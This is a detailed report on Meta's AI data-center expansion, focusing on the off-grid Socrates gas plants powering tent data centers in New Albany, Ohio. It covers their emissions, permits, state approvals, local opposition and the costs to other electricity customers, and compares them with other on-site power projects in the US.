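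On the July call, a JP Morgan analyst asked Zuckerberg why Meta was considering selling computing while also buying it from others. Zuckerberg said there was "nowhere near enough compute for all the demand", inside Meta or outside. He thought selling some would bring in money now, but selling all of it would be foolish because selling the output of AI models earns a higher margin than renting out the chips. He did not explain which capacity Meta was buying and which it might sell, or why it could not use the capacity it might sell instead of buying more. Li added that Meta was short of supply even for its existing business and still had profitable uses for more.

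Meta's purchases are better evidence for this than its statements. Li listed payments for other companies' cloud services among the reasons infrastructure costs rose in the second and third quarters. A company with a general surplus of computing capacity would not normally buy those services, although it could have too much capacity in one place, or of one kind, and too little in another.

By October Meta also had a product that needed the chips. More than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up its Muse personal agent in a month and a half, and about a quarter of them used it on any given day, according to Eastmoney's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会* (2026), a Chinese account of the third-quarter call. Muse uses so much computing that Meta had not yet launched it worldwide. Zuckerberg aimed to make it at least ten times as efficient within a year, and said Meta was building enough capacity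 over the next few years for more than a billion users. Even with that efficiency gain, serving a billion people would take about ten times the computing Muse uses now, if use per person stayed the same. Zuckerberg also said that Meta had found no limit to the computing it could usefully apply to its core business, but outsiders can't check this.

Kan and colleagues see short-term rentals as a sensible way for Meta to earn money while its researchers catch up. They would worry about a long contract that Meta could not end early, because it would tie up chips the researchers might need. The terms of the contracts are therefore a more useful test than whether Meta sells any computing at all. Kan and colleagues are optimistic about Meta, but they have a commercial interest, since SemiAnalysis sells data on its building program.

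The possibility of selling capacity weakens the claim that Meta urgently needed every chip for itself, but it also supports the argument that delay was costly. A tent ready early would have earned something even if Meta didn't need all the chips in it, as long as the shortage lasted.

### Whether the spending pays

Investors worry more broadly that Meta may be spending too much, however quickly it builds. In October 2025 Meta's shares fell sharply after Zuckerberg announced even higher spending for 2026. He told analysts, "We want to make sure we're not underinvesting," according to Bloomberg's *Meta's 2026 Plan to Spend Even More on AI Shakes Investors* (2025). In April 2026 Meta announced it would lay off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its staff, partly to offset the cost.

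Gerut (2026), in *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, reported the results a year after the share price fall:

| | Q3 2025 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure | $19.4 billion | $31 billion | $34.9 billion |
| Free cash flow | $10.6 billion | $0.8 billion | –$2.1 billion |

Free cash flow is the money left over after running costs and capital expenditure. Operating profit also fell, by 37 percent, but it would have risen by 11 percent without a $10 billion charge for a settlement over young people's safety. The settlement probably explains little of the $12.7 billion fall in free cash flow, since Meta will pay it over a decade. Capital expenditure rose by $15.5 billion in a year, which is more than the whole fall.

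Meta may need to raise hundreds of billions of dollars over several years, according to a company filing described in EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Negative $2.12 Billion Free Cash Flow as AI Spending Rises* (2026). It is creating a new class of non-voting shares that it could use to raise money, though it had no specific plan to do so.

Zuckerberg said in the release announcing the results that "our investments are paying off" (Meta, 2026). Revenue had grown by 26 percent, and the shares rose more than 5 percent in after-hours trading. Li said in July that improved AI models had raised ad clicks by 8.3 percent and conversions on Facebook, such as purchases, by 15.7 percent. With $82.4 billion in cash and securities, Meta can easily afford one quarter of slightly negative cash flow. Kan and colleagues had counted Zuckerberg's willingness to accept negative cash flow as an advantage over competitors.

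This evidence supports AI spending in general more than it supports spending on Prometheus. The advertising gains come from systems that choose posts and ads, and Meta has not said how much of them depends on its largest training cluster. The return on Muse is still a forecast. Zuckerberg expects high profits within several years and said Meta's existing business could pay for the expansion until then. Melissa Otto of S&P Global wrote before the results that investors still wanted to know how the spending would turn into shareholder returns, and the October figures don't show how.

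The cost-of-delay calculation shows that leaving a billion dollars' worth of equipment idle is expensive once Meta has decided to buy it. It doesn't show that buying the equipment was a good idea, and a company can build quickly and still waste money.

### Speed without on-site gas

In February 2026, a few months before his newsletter about Meta's tents, Thomas argued in another Cleanview newsletter that Google was proving large data centers can be built quickly without on-site gas. He based this on documents showing how Google gets power fast without abandoning its clean energy goals.

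His argument is about the power supply and does little to weaken the case for tents. Meta's earlier tents drew electricity from substations already on its sites, so a company can put up tents quickly without building a gas plant next to them. Where the grid has spare capacity, on-site gas may save no time.

Meta did not address Google's approach on its July call, but Li's remarks suggest it would reply that it wants as much capacity as it can get in 2026 and 2027 and will use whatever supply is available first. That justifies the Socrates plants only if grid power at New Albany would have taken longer. The long waits that Fisher and Abi-Nader describe make this plausible, but they are general figures, and Meta has not published when the local utility could have supplied 400 MW. Google also has an AI cluster in central Ohio, so its wait for power there would be a fairer comparison. If the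 grid could have supplied Meta by late 2026, the gas plants saved no time, and their extra fuel and exhaust were avoidable.

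## What do the gas plants mean for air, climate and neighbors?

If Socrates South supplied 200 MW all year, it would release roughly 890,000 metric tons of carbon dioxide, almost 50% more than a combined-cycle plant would for the same electricity. Its smog-forming pollution is probably better controlled than local campaigners suggest. But Williams is putting several such plants in one corner of Licking County, and the state approved two of the first three through a fast-track process meant for industrial sites.

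### What the air permits allow

Burning gas at high temperature makes nitrogen and oxygen from the air combine into nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog. Incomplete burning produces carbon monoxide, and the exhaust also contains particles fine enough to reach deep into the lungs. A company needs an air permit from the Ohio Environmental Protection Agency (Ohio EPA) before installing the generators. The totals people usually quote from these permits are potential emissions, which are maximums, and a plant normally emits less.

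*Tell the Ohio EPA* (2026), an appeal by the campaign group Save Ohio Parks, lists the totals in the draft permit for the third plant, Socrates the Younger. Becker gives similar totals for Neo, the fourth plant Williams has proposed for Meta at New Albany. For Socrates South, the table combines Measured AI's greenhouse gas figure with rough estimates for the other pollutants.

| Potential emissions, US tons a year | Socrates South | Socrates the Younger | Neo |
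|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen oxides | about 120 (estimate) | 148 | 243 |
| Carbon monoxide | about 150 (estimate) | 186 | 245 |
| Particulate matter | about 90 (estimate) | 104 | 197 |
| Greenhouse gases | 1,514,024 | 1,825,295 | 3,471,813 |

The estimates assume that Socrates South emits as much of each pollutant per ton of greenhouse gas as Socrates the Younger. They may be too low, because piston engines tend to pollute more for the same fuel. Socrates South has fifteen of them, and Socrates the Younger will have four. Socrates North has the same equipment as Socrates South, so its totals should be similar.

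Save Ohio Parks objects that the draft permit exempts Socrates the Younger from using "best available technology", Ohio's standard for new sources of pollution. The exemption applies because each of the 24 turbines and engines would emit less than 10 tons a year of each pollutant, although the whole plant would emit 10 to 18 times that limit. The plant's 148 tons of nitrogen oxides, for example, comes to about 6 tons per machine. A single turbine emitting the same total would not qualify, so the rule favors plants made of many small machines.

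Ohio applies the exemption's 10-ton test to what is left after any pollution controls, so exempt equipment may still treat its exhaust. The low totals suggest that Williams plans to use catalysts. According to an EPA summary, the permit for a combined-cycle plant in Ohio calls for selective catalytic reduction, which uses ammonia and a catalyst to turn nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water, and for a second catalyst that removes carbon monoxide. That permit allows about 69 tons of nitrogen oxides for every million tons of greenhouse gas, assuming all its totals cover the same equipment. The figure is 81 tons for Socrates the Younger and 70 for Neo. Without selective catalytic reduction, even a low-emission gas turbine typically releases about three times as much.

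Simple-cycle plants still pollute more per kilowatt-hour than combined-cycle plants because they burn more gas to produce the same amount of electricity. If Socrates the Younger is about as inefficient as Socrates South, it would emit roughly 75 percent more nitrogen oxides per kilowatt-hour than the combined-cycle plant.

Neo's totals for nitrogen oxides and carbon monoxide are each just under 250 tons, the level at which a new simple-cycle plant generally faces a stricter federal review. That review has also covered greenhouse gases. Companies often accept limits that keep them below the threshold, which is legal. Neo and Socrates the Younger together would exceed it. Federal rules can treat neighboring plants under common control as one source, but Ohio EPA has drafted a separate permit for each.

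The first permit, an installation permit, also lets a company run new equipment for up to a year under the Ohio Revised Code's *3704.03* (2025). BG Independent News reports that Williams must apply within 12 months for a federal operating permit for its Bowling Green plant. That permit sets monitoring and testing requirements, and the company must certify each year that it has complied. Plants that could emit 100 tons a year of a pollutant generally need such a permit, so the Socrates plants probably will too. Their test results will be better evidence of actual emissions than the potential totals.

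### Carbon dioxide from 200 MW

A plant running at a constant 200 MW generates 1.752 million megawatt-hours a year. At the heat rate estimated earlier for Socrates South, 9,600 Btu per kilowatt-hour, it emits 0.51 metric tons of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, or about 890,000 metric tons a year.

The permit total is much higher, at 1.37 million metric tons, because it assumes that every generator, including the spares, runs all year. With only four tents running, as there were at the end of August, the plant would emit about 580,000 metric tons a year.

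| Source of a constant 200 MW | Metric tons of CO₂ per megawatt-hour | Metric tons of CO₂ per year |
|---|---|---|
| Socrates South, estimated | 0.51 | 890,000 |
| Combined-cycle plant, from a heat rate of 6,500 Btu | 0.35 | 600,000 |
| Combined-cycle plant, from a BloombergNEF estimate | 0.37 | 650,000 |
| Average US grid power, 2022 | about 0.37 | 650,000 |
| Average power in the grid region around Ohio, 2022 | about 0.45 | 790,000 |

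The BloombergNEF figure comes from an estimate for a proposed 9.2 GW gas plant. Helen Kou, who leads the firm's US power analysis, told Bloomberg that such a plant would emit about 19.4 million metric tons a year if it used typical combined-cycle turbines and ran at 65 percent of capacity (Insurance Journal, 2026). Rhodium Group, another research firm, estimated 16.2 million.

Socrates South's emissions look worst when compared with those of an efficient new gas plant. They are only about 13 percent above the regional grid average, because the region still burns a good deal of coal. That average also understates what the grid would emit to serve a new data center. When demand rises by 200 MW, wind farms and nuclear plants can't usually produce more, so coal and gas plants supply most of the increase. In its first years, Socrates South may therefore emit no more than the grid would have emitted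 to power the same tents. It will compare less favorably if the grid becomes cleaner over the ten-year contract.

These figures exclude methane that leaks from wells and pipelines. Each 1 percent of the gas that leaks raises the warming effect over a century by about a tenth.

Socrates the Younger could add about 1.2 million metric tons a year. This estimate scales its potential emissions down from the 340 MW of generators reported by Argus Media to the 250 MW the state approved. Assuming Socrates North emits as much as Socrates South, the three approved plants would emit about 3 million metric tons a year at full load. That is about as much as 700,000 gasoline cars emit, based on the per-car figure in Insurance Journal's report. The plants can't reach this total before the third one opens in 2028.

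### How Ohio approved the plants

The Ohio Power Siting Board's *OPSB 2024 annual report* lists eight criteria for the board's decisions. They include the likely environmental impact and whether the design minimizes it, consistency with regional grid plans, compliance with air and water pollution laws, and the public interest. The board considers need only when it reviews power lines and gas pipelines, so it did not have to decide whether Meta needed a gas plant or whether another source of power would have been better. Two representatives of the local community vote on solar and wind projects, but not on gas plants.

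The three plants did not all go through the same approval process. A presentation by the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio, whose chair also heads the siting board, lists Socrates South under accelerated applications, a 90-day process for plants on existing industrial or power plant sites. Socrates South qualified because its 20 acres lie within a 740-acre industrial campus that Meta's subsidiary owns, Gas Processing News reported. Williams filed in March 2025, and the board approved the plant in June.

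Socrates North went through a full application, which takes 195 days, although the two plants have the same equipment. The board approved it in September 2025 with 30 conditions. Knox Pages gives a case number for Socrates the Younger, approved in June 2026, with the "BLN" suffix that marks accelerated cases. The board attached 36 conditions to that approval and said only that they were designed to minimize potential impacts during construction and operation. The terms aren't necessarily stricter than those for Socrates North, since many conditions in such cases are routine, such as obtaining other permits before starting work.

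Save Ohio Parks says the board approved Socrates the Younger "with no public notice or public hearing". It is wrong about the notice, because Will-Power OH published a legal notice describing the project and its planned start of construction in the third quarter of 2026. The complaint about the hearing is more substantial, because the board can approve an accelerated case without a hearing, and residents can then influence it only through written comments.

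Williams also did not name its customer when it first presented the plants to residents. An outreach specialist, Maggie McCauley, said only, "We have one customer, an industrial company," according to The Reporting Project's *Williams energy company offers details of power plant*. The board later named Meta's subsidiary in its announcements, but residents at the early presentation could not ask Meta about its plans.

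State leaders supported the plants from the beginning. Ohio Senate President Rob McColley wrote to the board on 19 March 2025, the month Williams filed its application, calling Socrates South an important step in meeting growing demand (McColley, 2025, *Support for Will-Power Project Socrates South Generation Site*). When the board approved Socrates North, its chair, Jenifer French, said such projects "meet a vital need".

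The board can approve a plant before Ohio EPA decides on its air permit. It approved Socrates the Younger in June 2026, and the public was still commenting on the draft air permit in October. The same could happen with Neo. The Ground Rules' *data centers and gas power in New Albany, Ohio*, a residents' campaign site, lists 17 December 2026 as the tentative date for the board's decision. Ohio EPA has scheduled its hearing on Neo's air permit for that evening and will accept comments for three more days. The board can make its approval conditional on the permit, but residents who oppose the plant because of its emissions may find that the board has already made the main decision against them.

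A vote elsewhere in Ohio suggests that local opposition may carry little weight. On 3 November, people in Ashville voted 1,469 to 331 against their village's deal with the data center developer EdgeConneX. Sixteen days later, the board approved the company's 800 MW gas plant there, according to Thomas (2026), in *Ohio Regulators Just Approved a Data Center Gas Plant*. The referendum was about the village's deal, so it did not bind the board.

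### Noise and the response in New Albany

Noise is a reasonable concern because the plants run day and night. Thirty equally loud machines together are about 15 decibels louder than one, which most people would hear as nearly three times as loud. The sound falls by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, and walls and mufflers reduce it further. The level at the nearest homes at night matters most to neighbors, because there is little traffic then to mask the sound.

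The announcements of the three approvals give no decibel limit. Ohio's siting rules require a gas plant developer to predict the noise and explain how it will reduce it, and the board can add limits as conditions. *Socrates Power Solution Facilities*, Williams' project page, says the company is committed to being a good neighbor, but nobody can tell whether Socrates South is quiet enough without a published noise figure or measurements taken at night while the plant is at full load.

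Local concern has grown with the number of plants. The Ground Rules counts seven gas plants, built or planned, in and next to the New Albany business park, with a total of 1,936 MW. Williams has built or planned four of them for Meta, totaling 1,150 MW. The siting board has not yet decided on Neo or PowerConneX New Albany 3, an EdgeConneX project. Miller (2026) reports in *Public hearing on another gas-fired power plant for a data center* that the case file for a seventh plant in western Licking County, evidently the EdgeConneX one, describes effects on wetlands, the watershed and air quality.

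Every seat in New Albany's council chamber was taken on 3 November 2026. Attendees counted 65 to 70 people, and 11 spoke about the gas plants. In a December letter, the city council said it had directed staff to hire an environmental consultant and plan a network of air quality monitors, and would create a commission to study data centers. The Ground Rules notes that the letter gives no dates or budgets. The City of New Albany's *On-site Natural Gas Generation* says the city is committed to transparency and has set up a website about the plants.

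Air monitors would be useful, but they are arriving too late for the city to measure what the air was like before Socrates South started running in July. The city could still take readings before the third plant starts.

The Ground Rules has also estimated how many deaths the plants' fine particles would cause if all seven ran at full output all year. The group says this is a statistical figure spread over millions of people in several states. Running every generator all year is unrealistic. Save Ohio Parks says that up to 11,500 children live in the project area of Socrates the Younger. That is a reason to monitor the air, but the number of children does not show how much pollution they would breathe, which depends on the wind, the height of the stacks and the distance.

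Supporters point to jobs and taxes. Fisher and Abi-Nader credit Socrates South with over 6,300 jobs during construction and $640 million in pay and benefits, which is hard to believe for one plant. *Project Socrates* (2025), a Mangum Economics study that Williams commissioned, estimated that the matching northern plant would employ about 350 construction workers for a year. Including the effects on other businesses, the study estimated 690 job-years in Ohio and $71.3 million in wages and benefits. The total budget for construction and development was $283.8 million, less than half the pay and benefits that Fisher and Abi-Nader report. Their figures presumably cover several projects or include indirect effects across the country. Mangum Economics expects the northern plant to employ 22 people directly once it is running.

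### Who pays for the grid?

The main public argument for the Socrates plants is that they protect other electricity customers. When a large data center joins the grid, the utility may have to build new lines and substations, and other customers can have to pay for some of them. Fisher and Abi-Nader argue that with an off-grid plant, the developers, investors and data center owners pay for everything. When the board approved Socrates North, Ohio's governor, Mike DeWine, also said that the plant would help protect consumers from increased costs.

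This is an advantage for the 400 MW the first two plants can deliver. But Fisher and Abi-Nader themselves call the evidence that data centers raise electricity rates "mixed and inconclusive", so the saving is uncertain. It may also be temporary, because the utility may have to build the lines later if Meta connects the tents to the grid after the ten-year contract, as Cleanview expects, though the plants could then supply the grid as well.

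Regulators can also protect other customers when data centers connect to the grid. In July 2025 Ohio's utilities commission approved a tariff for data centers served by AEP, the utility around New Albany. It requires large new data centers to pay for at least 85 percent of the capacity they reserve, even if they use less. That makes it harder for a company to request expensive new lines and leave others with the bill. The fairest comparison for the Socrates plants is therefore a grid connection under this tariff. By that comparison, going off-grid would save other customers less than it would if the tariff didn't exist.

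Fisher and Abi-Nader say House Bill 15, a 2025 state law that encouraged behind-the-meter generation, made Socrates South possible. But the law took effect in August 2025, after the board approved the plant, so it can't explain the quick approval. It may have given Williams more legal certainty about selling power directly to Meta.

Off-grid plants can still affect other people's bills by raising the price of gas. At 200 MW, Socrates South burns about 44 million cubic feet a day, far too little to move the national price. If 13 GW of data centers, the upper forecast for the end of 2027, ran on equally inefficient plants, they would burn almost 3 billion cubic feet a day, or about 3 percent of US consumption. Gas plants often set the price of electricity on the regional grid, so higher gas prices would also raise electricity bills for households that have no connection with the data centers.

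Competition for equipment is a weaker objection here, because utilities mostly want large turbines for combined-cycle plants and Williams bought small industrial ones. The plants may still compete with utilities for transformers, switchgear and skilled workers.

The ten-year contract also commits Meta to gas, and the plants may well run longer than that. Once a company has paid for a plant, it tends to keep running it as long as the electricity sells for more than the fuel and upkeep cost. A grid connection could reduce this problem, because an inefficient simple-cycle plant would then probably run mainly when demand was high.

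The utilities commission also does not review these plants as it would a regulated utility's spending. This matters little for the cost of Meta's electricity, because Meta can protect its own interests when it negotiates a price. The neighbors are in a weaker position because they are not parties to the contract, and the siting board does not have to ask whether a cleaner supply was available.

### Meta's climate commitments

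Since 2020, Meta has bought enough renewable energy each year to match all of its electricity use. It also set a goal of net zero emissions across its business and suppliers by 2030, meaning it would remove as much greenhouse gas as it still caused. In November 2026, Scripps News reported that Meta was reconsidering the 2030 goal as its AI expansion sharply increased its emissions (Barrett, 2026, *Meta rethinks its 2030 climate goal as AI emissions soar*).

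Meta says it bases its renewable claim on purchases that add as much clean electricity to the grid as its operations use. That electricity does not have to reach its data centers, so Meta could run the tents on gas and still report that renewable energy matched their consumption. The purchases can help the climate if they lead to new wind and solar farms that would not otherwise exist, but they do not reduce the nitrogen oxides emitted in New Albany.

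At full load, the three approved plants would produce about 5.7 million megawatt-hours a year. To match that with clean power from Ohio, Meta would need nearly 3,000 MW of solar farms, assuming they produce 22 percent of their maximum output on average. That equals about 40 percent of the 7,420 MW of solar the state has approved since 2021. Meta could also buy clean power in other states.

WYSU (2026) reported in January that Meta was also investing in two Ohio nuclear plants, Perry and Davis-Besse, to increase their capacity. The planned increase is 430 MW, according to the utilities commission's presentation. If the added capacity ran 90 percent of the time, it would produce about 3.4 million megawatt-hours a year, 60 percent of what the three gas plants would produce. If this electricity replaced average power in the region, it would avoid about 1.5 million metric tons of carbon dioxide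 a year, equal to half of the gas plants' emissions.

Meta has said less about the gas plants. When asked about Apollo, the plant Williams is building for it at Bowling Green, Meta said its partners must comply with air quality regulations, according to McDowell News' *LEFT IN THE DARK*. The law requires plants to comply with their air permits, and the draft permit for Socrates the Younger would allow 1.8 million tons of greenhouse gas a year.

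## How far has this way of building spread?

Meta plans to use tents in at least three states, but New Albany is the only place known to combine them with off-grid gas plants. Elsewhere the two methods have spread separately. Meta's Tennessee campus runs on the public grid, and its campus near Bowling Green, Ohio, will have a gas plant, but no tents have been reported there. Many other companies are adopting on-site power, though most of what they have announced has not been built yet.

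### Thomas's three sites

In Cleanview's newsletter, Michael Thomas counted three tent data centers. One is at New Albany and one is in Tennessee, but he did not identify the third. Tom's Hardware placed it outside Ohio, but Thomas may have counted New Albany twice, because its southern and northern tents stand apart and have different gas plants. The third could also be in Montgomery, Alabama, where Epoch AI projects two tents.

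Eighteen tents at New Albany, two at Montgomery and at least one in Tennessee make 21, so the "dozens" in Thomas's X post is a slight exaggeration. "Across the US" fairly describes Meta's plans, but 18 of those 21 tents are in a single Ohio business park.

### Gallatin, Tennessee

The Tennessee site is almost certainly Meta's campus in Gallatin, a town of 43,000 northeast of Nashville. Bhattarai reports in *Meta Is Building Data Centers in Tents* that Meta received planning permission in October 2025 to expand the campus with fabric structures on steel frames. Bhattarai writes for LandGate, which sells land data to developers, and takes the story from the trade publication Data Center Dynamics. The post mistakenly gives the project's code name as Prometheus, which is the Ohio cluster, so its other details may also be wrong.

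The planned Building 5 at Gallatin may be a tent, although Cleanview's entry for it does not mention fabric. Cleanview lists the building at 135,000 square feet and 40 MW, due in 2027. It would be only slightly larger than a New Albany tent, and it would have almost twice as much power per square foot as the campus's conventional Building 4, which Cleanview lists at 99 MW and 626,689 square feet.

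If Building 5 opens in 2027, at least 14 months will have passed since Meta got permission. That is no faster than at New Albany, even though Gallatin already had a grid connection. Bhattarai's estimate that such structures go up in "weeks to months" can apply only to the shell.

Meta buys its electricity at Gallatin directly from the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility, the Nashville public radio station WPLN reported in September 2026. TVA keeps the amount confidential, but WPLN puts expected demand at about 300 MW once the campus is complete, with up to twelve buildings. That looks low, because Building 4 has 99 MW and Epoch AI's *Meta Gallatin* lists Building 1 with 87 MW of IT power, so those two alone would use more than 60 percent of the total.

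An existing connection is valuable in Gallatin because the city can't easily serve another large customer. Rosemary Bates, who heads its economic development agency, said the city lacked the infrastructure to serve one on a 600-acre tract it is annexing, according to Focal News' *Tennessee Data Centers Get Tax Breaks While Residents and Lawmakers Demand Answers* (2026). A new substation would take at least three years. Meta may avoid that wait by expanding its campus.

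People in Gallatin argue mostly about noise, water and taxes, because there is no gas plant there. Neighbors told WPLN about a low hum at night, and about dust and blasting during construction. One resident, Elizabeth Holmes, said that Meta sent her $2,500 after a blast shook her house, on condition that she not sue. These complaints are about the conventional buildings, so they may not be a good guide to how a tent would affect the neighbors.

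Gallatin gave Meta an estimated $19.5 million in tax breaks in 2020. Meta has since invested more than $1.5 billion. In the 2025–26 fiscal year it paid $2.45 million in place of property taxes, and the city received $531,000 of that. Bates said that Gallatin was "exponentially better financially" because of Meta. Councilman Pascal Jouvence disagreed and proposed a pause on new data centers so the city could study them and write suitable rules.

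Gallatin's council approved a 60-day pause on new applications on 28 July 2026. Scarano reports in *Gallatin council to consider moratorium on apartments and data centers* that the planning commission voted 5–2 in August to recommend a year-long moratorium, and that the council advanced it at a work session in September. By late November the city had imposed a six-month moratorium instead.

Mayor Paige Brown had doubted that a moratorium was needed. She told Rafferty, in *Gallatin city leaders weigh moratorium on data centers*, that the city would not consider another data center and should judge data centers like any other industry. She later conceded that the code needed to distinguish between types of data center. The moratorium probably does not stop Building 5, because it covers new projects and Meta received its permission almost a year earlier.

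### Louisiana and the Apollo plant

Meta said in 2025 that it planned to house part of Hyperion, its cluster in Richland Parish, Louisiana, in tents. No satellite count or permit like those for New Albany has shown how many tents, if any, Meta has built there. In July 2026 Meta confirmed an expansion that brings the campus to $50 billion, according to Axios' *Meta confirms expansion of $50B data center* (2026).

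Hyperion will also depend on gas, but through the grid. Holbrook and colleagues describe a 13-mile pipeline that will feed new combined-cycle plants owned by the utility Entergy, which will supply Meta with electricity. The pipeline should enter service in February 2028, 19 months after the company building it applied for federal approval. The new plants will burn less gas per kilowatt-hour than the Socrates plants, but Meta has to wait for Entergy to build them.

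Williams is using the same kind of power supply near Bowling Green, in northwestern Ohio, as at New Albany. On 3 February 2026, the Ohio Power Siting Board approved the company's 350 MW Apollo gas plant, which will have about 120 MW of batteries and no physical connection to the grid (*OPSB authorizes construction of Wood County power plant*, 2026). The customer is Liames LLC, a Meta shell company that is building a data center campus next door.

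Residents complained that they learned about the project only after years of land purchases and confidentiality agreements. Construction Owners' *Ohio Data Center Gas Plant Sparks Backlash* (2026), which is based on a press release, reports that Meta's campus received a 75 percent tax abatement for 15 years. Two homes are within 1,000 feet of the planned generators. Williams filed its notification on 5 November 2025, so approval took 90 days, the length of Ohio's accelerated process.

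Opponents also doubted Williams's statement that Apollo would not be a "major stationary source" of pollution, since it could emit more than 2.4 million tons of carbon dioxide a year. The statement can still be true, because the usual 250-ton test concerns pollutants such as nitrogen oxides.

Neither the board's announcement nor the opponents' account mentions tents at Bowling Green. The evidence for Meta's sites looks like this:

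| Site | Tents | Main power supply |
|---|---|---|
| New Albany, Ohio | Eighteen | Off-grid gas plants for the tents |
| Gallatin, Tennessee | At least one planned | TVA grid |
| Montgomery, Alabama | Two projected by Epoch AI | Unclear |
| Richland Parish, Louisiana | Planned for part of the cluster | Grid, supplied by new gas plants |
| Bowling Green, Ohio | None reported | Off-grid gas plant |

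Meta is also buying smaller generators. Holbrook and colleagues report that it has signed a deal for 300 to 500 MW with Enchanted Rock, which supplies half-megawatt units built around a V12 gas engine. They do not say where Meta will use the units.

### How much on-site power is running?

Thomas's study for Cleanview covers 59 data centers where developers plan to generate about 90 GW behind the meter, more than a quarter of all planned US data center capacity. Developers announced 92 percent of the 59 projects after the start of 2025. But only about 2 GW was running in mid-2026, at four sites, and three-quarters of that was at xAI's two Colossus sites.

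Another 1.2 percent of the 90 GW was under construction and 36 percent had permits. The rest existed only as announcements or early plans. Ohio had more under construction than any other state, with 736 MW for Meta and EdgeConneX at New Albany.

A permit is weak evidence that a plant will be built. Holbrook and colleagues found that a Texas application for 560 MW of fuel cells cost $900 and took less than a month to approve. Another campus, Nexus Hubbard, had contracted enough gas for only about 750 MW of the 5,230 MW of generators in its air permit application.

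Even a claim that construction has begun can be misleading. Fermi America says on its website that its Project Matador is under construction, but Cleanview saw no noticeable activity in months of satellite images. The company cannot raise the money to build because it has no tenant.

Newer counts differ widely because they measure different things. Occam Edge, a firm that analyzes infrastructure risk, tracks 12 projects that use on-site power as their main supply, with 10.6 GW announced, according to Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers*. In September 2026, Holbrook and colleagues counted 75 GW of binding equipment orders for on-site AI power, about 20 GW of that placed in the second quarter.

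| Source and date | What it counts | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Cleanview, mid-2026 | All announced US projects | about 90 GW |
| Occam Edge, summer 2026 | Announced projects powered mainly on site | 10.6 GW |
| Holbrook and colleagues, September 2026 | Binding equipment orders | 75 GW |
| Cleanview, mid-2026 | Generators already running | about 2 GW |
| Holbrook and colleagues, end of 2026 | IT power supplied on site in the US, projected | about 3 GW |

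Binding orders are better evidence than announcements because the buyer has paid a deposit, but they don't guarantee that a data center will be built. Holbrook and colleagues describe speculators who order turbines without a site for them, and a growing resale market that includes orders from failed projects. In one resale, the buyer paid 16 percent above the original price for an earlier delivery slot, or 46 percent with all costs included.

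Thomas expects 2.8 to 3.2 GW of generators to be running at the end of 2026. He forecasts 5 to 13 GW for the end of 2027, but the total would reach 13 GW only if every project with a signed tenant finished on time. About 10 GW would have to start up during 2027. Williams took about 14 months to build Socrates South, so at that pace crews would have had to start building nearly all of these plants by the end of October 2026.

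Thomas's mid-2026 figure of about 1 GW for plants under construction, which makes this look almost impossible, was probably too low. Holbrook and colleagues wrote in September that OpenAI would "imminently" start operations at a campus in Shackelford County, Texas, with more than five hundred engines of 4.25 MW each, or over 2 GW at a single site. They also expect on-site power to at least double each year from 3 GW, which implies 6 GW or more of IT power by the end of 2027. A total near the middle of Thomas's range seems more likely than 13 GW.

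The list of buyers has also grown. Microsoft signed for more than 5 GW of on-site capacity in roughly the first eight months of 2026. Google, whose grid-based projects Thomas had praised in February, plans 900 MW of fuel cells in Wyoming alongside more than 1 GW of large gas turbines.

### Where data centers use aircraft engines

Google also has the clearest large example of aeroderivative turbines, which are based on aircraft engines but may never have flown. Holbrook and colleagues report that it is deploying 930 MW of them off-grid at a campus in Armstrong County. Holbrook and colleagues put each machine at 30 to 115 MW, so the campus would need between 9 and 31 turbines.

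Some developers want engines that have flown, such as those from old Boeing 747s. The Information reports that xAI is using refurbished General Electric aircraft engines. Converting an aircraft engine to generate power includes removing the large front fan and outer casing and adapting the combustion chamber to burn natural gas or diesel.

The $1.25 billion order with Boom Supersonic is different because Boom is developing a supersonic airliner and its customer is buying new machines. The order is not evidence that Boom can deliver them on time.

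In November 2026, Kitson (2026), in *US tech giants are using engines from decommissioned military aircraft*, wrote that Google, Meta and Apple were turning to aircraft storage yards in the Arizona desert for engines. The article credits the news site Business AM and attributes the account of converted engines to The New York Times, so it is at best third-hand. It names no plant where any of the three companies uses such an engine, and the only user it identifies is xAI in Mississippi.

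The headline's reference to military aircraft is also poorly supported, because the storage yards hold both military and commercial jets and Kitson does not say which kind supplied the converted engines. The article's estimate that 4,000 retired jets at one base could produce 40,000 MW assumes about 10 MW from every aircraft there, whatever the state of its engines. Converted engines can power a data center in "as little as two years", which is slower than Williams managed with new industrial turbines at Socrates South.

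The Virginia turbines that neighbors compared to jet engines are industrial machines too. They are eight Solar SMT-130s at a data center run by the developer Vantage.

Aircraft-derived turbines may become a smaller part of the market. The main manufacturers have sold out their turbines until after 2030, partly because utilities also want them, and Holbrook and colleagues see orders shifting strongly toward piston engines. Caterpillar has the largest share of equipment in the projects Thomas tracks, at 33 percent, mostly from piston engines and Solar's industrial turbines.

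### xAI's turbines in court

By May 2026 xAI had nearly 60 gas turbines at its two Colossus sites. Mississippi let xAI run the Southaven turbines without an air permit, treating power-plant turbines on trailers as temporary equipment. Opponents are challenging that decision in federal court, largely over whether being on a trailer makes a turbine temporary.

Federal rules exempt some portable engines that stay on a site for less than a year. But Holbrook and colleagues write that the exemption covers only piston engines, because any turbine that burns at least 10 million Btu an hour falls under a federal emission standard. A turbine of roughly 1 MW would reach that level, and xAI's average about 25 MW. The Environmental Protection Agency confirmed the rule in January 2026. That seems to favor the opponents, but the court still has to decide how the rule applies to Mississippi's exemption.

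In March 2026, Mississippi's permit board unanimously approved a permanent 1.2 GW plant with 41 turbines for xAI. The approval covers future operation and does not settle whether the earlier operation was legal. The civil rights organization NAACP has also sued over Colossus 1, according to Axios. Kitson reports that the federal government has intervened in court on xAI's side because it considers leadership in AI a matter of national security.

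In October 2026, an 18-month moratorium on data centers failed in Memphis on a 6–6 vote, and the city council instead halted approvals for 135 days, according to West Kentucky Star's *Memphis rejects data center moratorium in favor of 135-day review*.

### Outages, refused permits and the developers' answers

Project Jupiter, the New Mexico campus that Oracle is developing for OpenAI, has had the most trouble with permits. Its developer originally applied for two gas plants, each with proposed emissions just under the 250 tons a year at which a plant counts as a major source. One could have emitted 521 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, but the developer promised to hold it to 248.9. State regulators did not think they could enforce a limit with so little margin.

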